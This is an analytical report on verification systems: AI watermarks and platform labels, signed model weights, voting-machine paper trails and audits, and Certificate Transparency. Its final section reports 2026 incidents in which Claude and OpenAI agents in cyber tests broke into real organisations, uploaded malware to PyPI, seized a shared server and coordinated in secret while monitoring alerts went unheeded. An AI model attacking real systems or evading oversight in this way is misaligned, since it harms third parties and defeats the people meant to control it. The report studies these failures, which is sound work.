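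According to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026), Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos, and its Gemini app, search engine and browser together handle over a million checks a day. At a million a day, checking each marked image and video once would take almost 500 years. Nobody needs to check most pictures, but these figures suggest that people look up only a tiny share of what they see. According to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026), Google bars bulk queries, so a researcher cannot use the public tool to screen a large collection.

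Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to read the Content Credentials on Claude's files, but as of early December 2026 Anthropic offered its text detector only as a private preview. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who may apply, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses that must check their own output. A reader who suspects that Claude wrote a letter therefore has to find an approved organisation willing to test it.

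Restricting access to the detector may be justified, because a forger with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But the restriction also prevents most readers of watermarked text from checking for the watermark.

### What social platforms do with the labels

Checking a Content Credential requires no secret key, so any platform could do it and tell its users the result. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters tested whether platforms did by making a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirming that it had a Content Credential and posting it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real, but the notice was in a description that viewers had to click to see, and it did not mention AI.

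The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33 per cent). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA's work, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

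When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Much of the failure came from companies using different marks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared how the three AI companies in the second test marked their files with what each platform could read:

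| Maker | Mark | Labelled by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A simple Content Credential | LinkedIn, Pinterest, YouTube | Apparently Instagram |
| Google | A more complex Content Credential | LinkedIn | Pinterest, apparently Instagram |
| Meta | A plain metadata field, without a signature | Pinterest, and Instagram for some images | LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube |

LinkedIn missed everything from Meta, and Pinterest missed everything from Google, so each scored about two-thirds. IPTC recommends that AI companies add both kinds of mark, which would be an easy improvement, though platforms would still have to display what they read.

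Platforms have changed their practices since these tests. YouTube made its labels more prominent in May 2026 and began applying some automatically, according to Black Enterprise's *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, and X was testing automatic labels in November, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

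### What viewers make of a label

A label that viewers see may still mislead them. Research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, mentioned in The Washington Post, found that labels did inform people that content was fake. But European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* reviews several experiments and describes mixed effects. Labels made some people less willing to believe accurate claims. They also reduced belief in both true and false headlines, because readers assumed AI had produced the whole article without supervision.

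Seeing labelled content may also lead people to find unlabelled content more truthful, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. This is a serious problem for platforms that label only a third or a half of their AI content, because their labels could make the unlabelled AI content more convincing.

### Signed weights and bills of materials

People who download a model need to know that nobody has swapped or altered it on the way. The publisher can hash each file of weights and sign the list of hashes, so anyone can check the downloaded files against the list. Like the published hash of a checkpoint, the signed list doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or whether the model contains a backdoor.

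An AI bill of materials supplies some of the missing history by listing the datasets, software and settings that went into a model. Developers normally write this documentation themselves, so users have to trust them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a neutral platform train the model and write the record.

A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings to a platform, which trains the model in an isolated environment. The platform records these inputs, the software and computing resources used, the finished model, its test results and the logs. It hashes the files, signs a record linking the inputs to the outputs, and signs a bill of materials that refers to this record. A verifier can check both signatures with the platform's public key and compare a dataset or model with its recorded hash.

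The platform took about 0.4 seconds to produce the bill of materials, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The test varied the number of passes through the data but not the size of the files, so it gives little indication of how long it would take to hash a model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

The greater drawback is that the platform restricts developers. Vandendriessche and colleagues do not let users run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. Their prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow. A frontier developer, whose training code is a large part of its advantage, would be unlikely to accept these limits, although secure hardware might one day relax them. The platform also cannot detect a poisoned dataset, and someone who stole its signing key could forge records for models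 it never trained.

Even a good AI bill of materials is useful only if people read it. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software, which have existed for longer.

### PyPI's unused signatures

Software publishers have already signed files, but few people checked the signatures. For years, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of packages for the Python programming language, let package authors upload signatures made with the encryption system PGP. It stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023.

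Donald Stufft's announcement, *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reported an audit which found that authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 keys, over three years. About 30 per cent of the keys were missing from the major public directories, and nearly half of the others could not support a meaningful check either, which left 36 per cent usable. Even if those usable keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered only 0.3 per cent of the files uploaded in that time. PyPI concluded that it could no longer justify supporting PGP signatures.

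These figures show how many signatures users could have checked. Users probably checked far fewer, because pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, ignored PGP signatures. To check one, a user had to find the author's key, decide whether to trust it and run a separate program. Publishers of signed weights will face the same problem unless the software that downloads a model also checks its signature and does not load the model if the check fails.

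### Marking duties in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those that were already on the market, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Providers that ignore it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Organisations must also disclose that any deepfakes they publish are artificial, and that text they publish on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

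A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. It combines signed metadata with watermarks (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking and detection.

The Act requires AI companies to add the marks, but EU law does not generally require social platforms to show them. European Law Blog notes that the EU's Digital Services Act lists deepfake labels only as one measure that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks. In some countries, it is also unclear who will check the marks. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator PTS has the job only until 31 December 2026. Dagens PS's *2 december* reports that the instructions for the agency replacing it do not mention supervision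 under the AI Act.

China gives platforms more responsibility for checking and labelling content. Since 1 September 2025, its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, to add a visible label too. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If they find none, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must label it as possibly or suspected AI-generated. Only independent tests could show how reliably platforms check for hidden labels.

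### What a missing mark shows

A missing mark doesn't show that a person made the work, though people may start to assume it does as marking becomes a legal duty. The model may not add marks, a platform may have stripped the metadata, or the text may be too short or heavily rewritten. Anthropic warns that even on some of its supported models, changing settings such as the temperature can weaken the watermark. OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT's answers only for users in the EU, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*.

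A missing label is weak evidence that an image is real, as an estimate based on Indicator's results shows. Suppose that half of the images on a platform are AI-generated and that the platform never mislabels a real photograph. If it labels 33 per cent of the AI images, as the five platforms together did in the first test, 40 per cent of the unlabelled images are still AI-generated. At LinkedIn's later rate of 67 per cent, the figure is 25 per cent. The share would be higher among images meant to deceive, because a forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

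Defenders of Content Credentials reasonably reply that an honest publisher benefits even if forgers never sign anything. A broadcaster that signs its footage lets other newsrooms confirm that a clip came from the broadcaster and that nobody has altered it since. A forger who attributes a fake clip to the broadcaster cannot produce the signature. TV Technology calls this a chain of custody, and Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's committee on provenance, considers it vital both when a newsroom receives material and when it publishes.

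This works best when one organisation sends the file directly to another. On a platform that strips credentials, the genuine clip loses its signature and viewers can't tell it from the forgery, though a suspicious journalist could still ask the broadcaster for the signed original. Honest people who don't sign also face a risk. Bandara told The Washington Post that in the worst case, people would have to distrust every picture until someone authenticates it. A bystander who films a real event on an old phone would then have more trouble being believed than a broadcaster with the right equipment.

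## Paper ballots and web certificate logs: checking left to others

Few outsiders have had the chance to check an AI developer's records, so there is little evidence of how they would use it. Outside checks have a longer history in elections and web security. Election officials in parts of the United States rely on voters to check a printed copy of their choices, but most voters don't. On the web, anyone can search the public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. Even so, a large internet company overlooked a dozen unauthorised certificates for its own service. Both checks are far easier than repeating part of a training run.

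### What a paper trail can reveal

Voting machines that keep votes only in electronic memory leave nothing to recount when they fail. *SOBA* (2011), a paper on election audits, reports that a programming error in Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost more than 4,000 votes in 2004. Most American voters now leave a paper record. Many fill in a ballot by hand, and a scanner counts it. Some vote on an electronic machine that also prints each vote for the voter to inspect before casting it. This printed record is called a voter-verified paper audit trail, and *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) compares it to a cash-register printout that the voter cannot touch.

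Others use a ballot-marking device. The voter makes choices on a touchscreen, the device prints them on a paper ballot, and the voter takes the ballot to a scanner. The paper is the official record. These devices help voters with disabilities, offer several languages and stop people from choosing too many candidates by accident. In 2021, about 21 per cent of American voters lived in places that used them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

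Suppose malicious software makes a device show a vote for Garcia on the screen but print one for Hill. If the voter doesn't notice, the scanner counts a vote for Hill, and so does anyone who recounts the paper by hand. A later audit cannot reveal the misprint, because the auditors have only the paper, which is authentic and complete but records the wrong vote. Only the voter knows which name should be there, and because the ballot is secret, the auditors cannot trace the paper back to the voter and ask.

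### Do voters look?

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reported the first realistic test of whether voters would notice errors on their printed ballots. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines that they had bought on eBay and reprogrammed. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Every printed ballot had an error in one of its 13 contests.

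Without any reminder, 40 per cent of participants looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Other participants got various kinds of help:

| Help given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
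| After voting, a poll worker said the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After voting, a poll worker asked whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The two spoken prompts after voting raised detection to 14 per cent on average. Adding a list raised it to 73 per cent among the 26 people who followed the list. The sign and the early reminder made no measurable difference. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

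Twelve participants wrote that the paper reassured them or that they would only be comfortable voting on paper, but only three of them had noticed the error on their own ballot. When a poll worker asked one voter about the printout, the voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argue that a low overall detection rate doesn't show whether voters fail to look or look and miss the error. In their mock election, only 25 of 108 voters examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 found at least one change. Reminders raised the share of voters who looked from 2 to 44 per cent. They conclude that voters can detect errors but mostly don't try, which would make the problem one of motivation and education.

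The Ann Arbor results only partly support this. Of the voters who got no help and looked at the paper, about one in five noticed the error. When a poll worker told people that the paper was the official record, nearly everyone looked, but few reported anything. Kortum and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because they all carried a list of candidates and, in half the test conditions, the printout had errors in 40 per cent of the contests.

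In a later experiment, people given a list and a clear instruction checked printed ballots almost perfectly. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people to compare the printout with how they had voted and mark any differences. Over 1,440 contests, the participants missed three changes and reported one that wasn't there. Most of those contests had not changed, so the share of changes found is a fairer measure. If the participants were spread evenly over the test conditions, they found about 221 of 224 changes.

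In the experiment, checking this well took an average of 57 seconds for a ballot with five contests and 226 seconds for one with 40. Voters in real elections spend far less time. At a 2018 primary in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, observers watched 87 voters handle a ballot with 18 contests. According to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, 47 per cent didn't look at the printout, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. At the experiment's pace for 40-contest ballots, checking 18 contests would take about 100 seconds.

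A larger study in Georgia found much the same on Election Day 2020, when observers in 39 precincts timed more than 4,000 voters. One in five didn't check the printout, 31 per cent looked for less than a second, 30 per cent for one to five seconds and 19 per cent for longer. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the study showed that voters do review their ballots. Even for the 49 per cent who looked for at least a second, that is true only if a glance counts as a review. A few seconds may be enough to check the vote for president, but not the whole ballot.

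### Why voters skip the check

For *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (2024), Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery watched 35 people in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore vote on paper and then on a ballot-marking device, and interviewed them after each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded the study. The devices printed voters' choices correctly. Of the 34 people with clear results, 11 checked the printed ballot carefully, 10 glanced at it and 13 didn't check it.

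Fewer than half understood that the device had not recorded their vote and that the scanned paper would count. Others thought their vote was already in the machine or "in the cloud", and that the printout was a backup or a receipt. One voter in Los Angeles thought the printout was a copy to keep. People also expected a printer to print what was on the screen, as a home printer does. They worried about their own mistakes, which they had already looked for on the review screen.

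The devices reinforced this belief. One displayed "This is your last chance to go back and make any changes" before printing, although a voter who finds an error on the paper can ask for a new ballot. After the paper printed, voters were working out where to take it when they should have been reading it.

These reasons suggest some simple improvements. Poll workers can ask voters about the printout after it comes out, officials can encourage voters to bring a list, and the polling place can have a separate table for checking. Bernhard and colleagues found that voters who got extra instructions took an average of 83 seconds to hand in their ballots, compared with 50 for those who didn't, which could lengthen queues. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures produces high detection rates in a real election.

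### How many complaints a fraud would cause

Not every voter has to check their ballot, because a few complaints might be enough to expose a rigged machine if officials can tell them apart from complaints caused by ordinary confusion. Bernhard and colleagues calculate how many complaints to expect.

Take a contest with a margin of 1 per cent and polling places with 1,000 voters each. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so a fraud needs about five altered ballots per polling place to close it. Some voters will notice and correct theirs, so the attacker has to misprint more than five. If voters correct a share d of the misprints,

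complaints = 5 × d / (1 − d).

At 20 per cent, the attacker has to misprint 6.25 ballots per polling place, and 1.25 voters complain. At 80 per cent, the attacker has to misprint 25, and 20 voters complain. The same formula gives the results for the rates measured in Ann Arbor:

| Share of misprints that voters correct | Misprints needed per 1,000 voters | Complaints per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
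| 6.6% (no help) | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 14% (spoken prompt after voting) | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 73% (prompt and list) | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |

Doubling a low detection rate therefore adds less than half a complaint per polling place, while raising a high rate from 73 to 80 per cent adds more than six. Two in three polling places might receive no complaints at the unassisted rate.

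Officials also have to decide how many complaints justify a response. Some voters will always report their own mistakes as errors, and an attacker could recruit people to complain falsely. If the margin were 0.5 per cent and officials investigated when 0.1 per cent of voters complained, the rule would work only if voters corrected at least 29 per cent of misprints. If officials reran the election only when 1 per cent complained, voters would have to correct 80 per cent.

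Restricting the devices to voters who need them helps more than most reminders would. In Maryland, 1.8 per cent of voters used them. An attacker would have to alter such a large share of those ballots that 1 per cent of the devices' users would complain, even at a detection rate of 6.7 per cent.

The calculation can also give reason to trust a result. Georgia's presidential margin in 2020 was just under 12,000 votes, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of misprinted ballots. If misprints had decided the result and voters had corrected only 6.6 per cent of them, roughly 400 people would have complained. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that misprints didn't decide the result, though a poll worker who thinks the voter made the mistake may never pass the complaint on.

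### A voter cannot prove the misprint

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that even a voter who spots an error cannot show officials that the device altered the vote. If the printed ballot shows Hill and the voter claims to have chosen Garcia, officials cannot tell whether the device changed the vote, the voter pressed the wrong name by mistake, or the voter is lying to discredit the election.

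Asking the voter to try again doesn't show whether the machine or the voter made the error. Appel points out in a comment below the Princeton CITP post that malicious software could be written not to alter ballots twice within ten minutes. The second ballot would then be correct, and the first would look like the voter's mistake. Several participants in Ann Arbor blamed themselves for the error.

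Appel, DeMillo and Stark therefore say that a voting system should be contestable and defensible. It is contestable if an error that changes the outcome can produce public evidence that the result is untrustworthy, and defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct result is correct. They hold that hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner meet both conditions, because voters mark the paper without a computer, and that ballot-marking devices meet neither.

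However, voters may correct fewer of their mistakes when they mark ballots by hand. In the study by Chapman and colleagues, 11 people made a mistake on a hand-marked ballot and only one fixed it, while 16 made mistakes on the devices and 11 fixed them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a system better protected against attackers may record more votes that the voter didn't intend.

Cryptography can give voters better evidence of some errors. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) describes codes that let a voter prove that a vote should have been counted. Someone making a false accusation would have to guess the code. But *vVote* (2014), which describes such a system, acknowledges that nobody can prove a misprint, because only the voter knows what they entered. To detect misprinting, officials would need a series of complaints about one machine and a comparison with other machines.

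As one remedy, Kortum and colleagues recommended in 2020 that officials cast test votes during the election. Testers follow a script, so what they entered is known. The software must not be able to recognise test votes, for example because testers vote before the polls open or move through the ballot unusually fast, so Kortum and colleagues suggest imitating the choices and timing of real voters.

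In the 1 per cent contest, at least 0.5 per cent of printouts would be wrong. By the sampling formula given earlier, about 600 realistic test votes would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one misprint. That is a small number for a whole state, but in a local contest with 2,000 voters it would mean three test votes for every ten real ones. An attacker could also target an unusual group that testers might not imitate, such as people who enlarge the text. Stark and Xie conclude in *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) that neither test votes nor counting how many printouts voters reject can reliably detect misprints that change an outcome.

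### Risk-limiting audits

If the paper ballots are accurate, officials can check the count without relying on voters. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of ballots with the announced result and keep sampling until the evidence for that result is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the announced result. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result survives the audit.

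Suppose officials announce that Garcia beat Hill by 60 per cent to 40, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In one common method, the auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random:

1. For each ballot for Garcia, they multiply the number by 1.2, which is Garcia's announced share divided by one half.
2. For each ballot for Hill, they multiply it by 0.8, which is Hill's share divided by one half.
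3. They stop and confirm the result when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Garcia and 60 for Hill, the number is

1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5,

and the audit ends. Had the true result been a tie, a random ballot would have been as likely to multiply the number by 1.2 as by 0.8. The average of the two is 1, so the number would have had no tendency to grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 would have been at most 1 in 20. If Hill had really won, the chance would have been smaller still.

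The number of ballots auditors must check depends mainly on the margin, not on how many people voted. With a result of 51 to 49, the same method needs about 15,000 ballots, and with a 1-point margin about 60,000. Auditors need far fewer if they can compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of it. With a 1-point margin, the scanner could produce the wrong winner only by misreading at least 0.5 per cent of the ballots, so around 600 comparisons without a discrepancy are enough.

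Before such audits, officials often found counting errors by luck, if at all. In 2006, misconfigured scanners miscounted ballots in a primary election in Pottawattamie County, Iowa. *SOBA* warns that similar errors may have changed other results undetected.

Bernhard and colleagues reported in 2020 that Colorado, Nevada and Rhode Island required statewide risk-limiting audits and that several other states were considering them. Virginia, Georgia and Pennsylvania have since run them statewide, and Oregon and Washington let counties use them instead of older methods, which typically check a fixed share of ballots whatever the margin. In Colorado, after the counties submit their results, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to check, so the counties cannot prepare for the sample. An AI developer should commit to its training record before the challenge for the same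 reason.

An audit of this kind cannot correct a false paper trail. In an early abstract reproduced by Election Law Blog, Appel, DeMillo and Stark stress that such an audit tests only whether officials counted the paper correctly. In 2020, Georgia officials recounted the presidential votes on all 5 million ballots by hand, which was strong evidence about the count. But for ballots printed by a device, the evidence that the names were right still depended on voters checking them, and about half had barely looked.

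### How Certificate Transparency works

The web has a similar problem with identity. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and most can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or compromised authority can let an impostor pose as the bank.

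In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a false certificate for Google, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google learned of it more than a month after the issue date, when a user there reported a browser warning. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several transparency logs. These are public lists, run by different organisations, to which anyone can add valid entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them.
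2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry soon, usually within 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate without timestamps from enough logs, usually at least two. Chrome and Apple's Safari have done this since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.
4. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert the owners of web addresses to certificates issued in their names.
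5. An owner who didn't ask for a certificate tells the authority to revoke it. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that makes serious errors.

The logs are Merkle trees, so a log's operator can prove with only a few hashes that the log has kept its old entries. In the eight-record tree described earlier, suppose an observer saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight, the operator supplies h5678, and the observer checks that hashing h1234 and h5678 together gives the new root. If anyone had changed one of the first four entries, the result would not match. Observers also have to compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator could show them different trees.

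The browser rule in step 3 deals with missing records, a problem that commitments alone cannot solve. If an attacker keeps a false certificate out of the logs, the main browsers will reject it. No equivalent rule yet stops a developer from using the results of an unrecorded training run.

The logs do not check whether a certificate is legitimate. An unauthorised certificate is timestamped like any other, and nothing happens until somebody recognises that it is unauthorised.

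### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet company, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up web addresses for devices. In early September 2025, someone posted to a public mailing list about three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued in May without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates had by then been in public logs for about four months.

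Cloudflare searched further and found twelve certificates, issued between February 2024 and August 2025. The first had therefore been publicly visible for about a year and a half. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests, and it revoked them. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept the traffic and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's Windows trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

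Cloudflare was well placed to catch this, since it runs transparency logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates. In its public account of the incident, it admitted that its own alerts had not covered certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. It also managed too many names for staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because so many alerts were irrelevant, it had left them switched off for some of its addresses. The record was authentic, public and easy to search, but Cloudflare was not paying enough attention to it.

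### Incentive, skill and standing

The people who could check ballots and certificates differ in their incentive to look, their skill at recognising an error and their standing to make others act:

| Who could check | Incentive | Skill | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter with a printed ballot | Weak, since one vote rarely decides anything and checking takes time | Good with a list, poor from memory | Can get a new ballot but cannot prove the misprint |
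| Officials running a risk-limiting audit | A legal duty in some states | A fixed procedure | Can order a full hand count |
| The owner of a web address | Strong, since an impostor could harm its users | High in large companies, if they have good filters | Can demand revocation and publish the certificate |
| An outside researcher | Curiosity or reputation | High, but may not know what the owner authorised | Can publish the certificate but relies on others to act |

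The owner of a web address has much better evidence than the voter. A certificate carries the signature of the authority that issued it, so Fina could not deny having issued the twelve. Fina also had to be able to show that it had checked who controlled 1.1.1.1, so Cloudflare did not have to prove that it had never requested the certificates. One message to a mailing list was therefore enough to get them revoked, while hundreds of voters might complain about misprints without establishing that there were any.

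However, Cloudflare had good evidence available and did not check it. Election officials in states that require risk-limiting audits must start by a set date, draw a sample and follow a set rule if the numbers don't match. Cloudflare set its own rules for monitoring, and nobody noticed that those rules left a gap.

Strangers can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone who works on web security knows that Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1 and would be surprised to see a Croatian authority issue a certificate for it. An unauthorised certificate for a small shop looks like the millions of others in the logs. Only the shop's owner could tell that it was false, and the owner has probably never heard of Certificate Transparency.

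## AI test records that were kept and read too late

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers, and the companies' own logs recorded it. One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The companies had less excuse for not reading their logs sooner than a shop owner who has never heard of Certificate Transparency has for not reading its logs.

Most of this happened in tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. In these tests, the company runs the model as an agent and keeps a transcript of its reasoning, commands and results. The models ran without the safeguards that protect the companies' products, in environments that should have had no open connection to the internet.

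### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began to search the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. That day it found signs that Claude had done so in some runs, and it stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July it had identified six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

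Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open without knowing it.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, whose automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic says monitoring its logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

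A random sample of 3,200 runs would probably have missed all six, which made up about one in 23,500. By the sampling formula given earlier, it would have had a 13 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 95 per cent chance would have required checking about 55,000 runs. Anthropic instead had AI agents search the transcripts, which took about a day.

The quick search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered this in August, while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

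Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is evidence that the search could detect similar incidents, but not that it could detect other kinds.

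Even after finding the right transcripts, Anthropic misread them. In July it blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test setups, because Claude had kept writing that the systems it reached were part of a simulation. When its researchers later re-ran parts of the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and regrets inferring so much about Claude's beliefs from its writing.

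### OpenAI's warnings before the attack

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic, because its staff and monitoring tools noticed parts of the activity as it happened. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
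| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took it offline and fixed the flaws, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
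| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and identified its own agents as the likely attackers |

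OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to recognise what its own records showed. It reported the credentials to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

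Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In partial defence, it says it has no evidence that agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May was connected to the July attack, and that the July agents exploited a different flaw from the one it had just fixed. It also says that on 19 July nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.

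This is a fair reason not to treat the whole period from May to July as one undetected attack, but it is a less convincing reason to discount the May sighting. OpenAI says it trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, so shutting both down in May might have changed what the model learned as well as what it could reach.

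### Would OpenAI's product monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged the activity. It reports that its product filters classify the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. It also ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead, on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

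The filter result is weak evidence because models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software. A filter that also flags honest attempts would raise alarms throughout the test, so it couldn't show when an agent had started attacking a real target. The auto-review result is more persuasive, though OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and people read it. The new system's alert would have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the test.

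### What METR and Redwood examined

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

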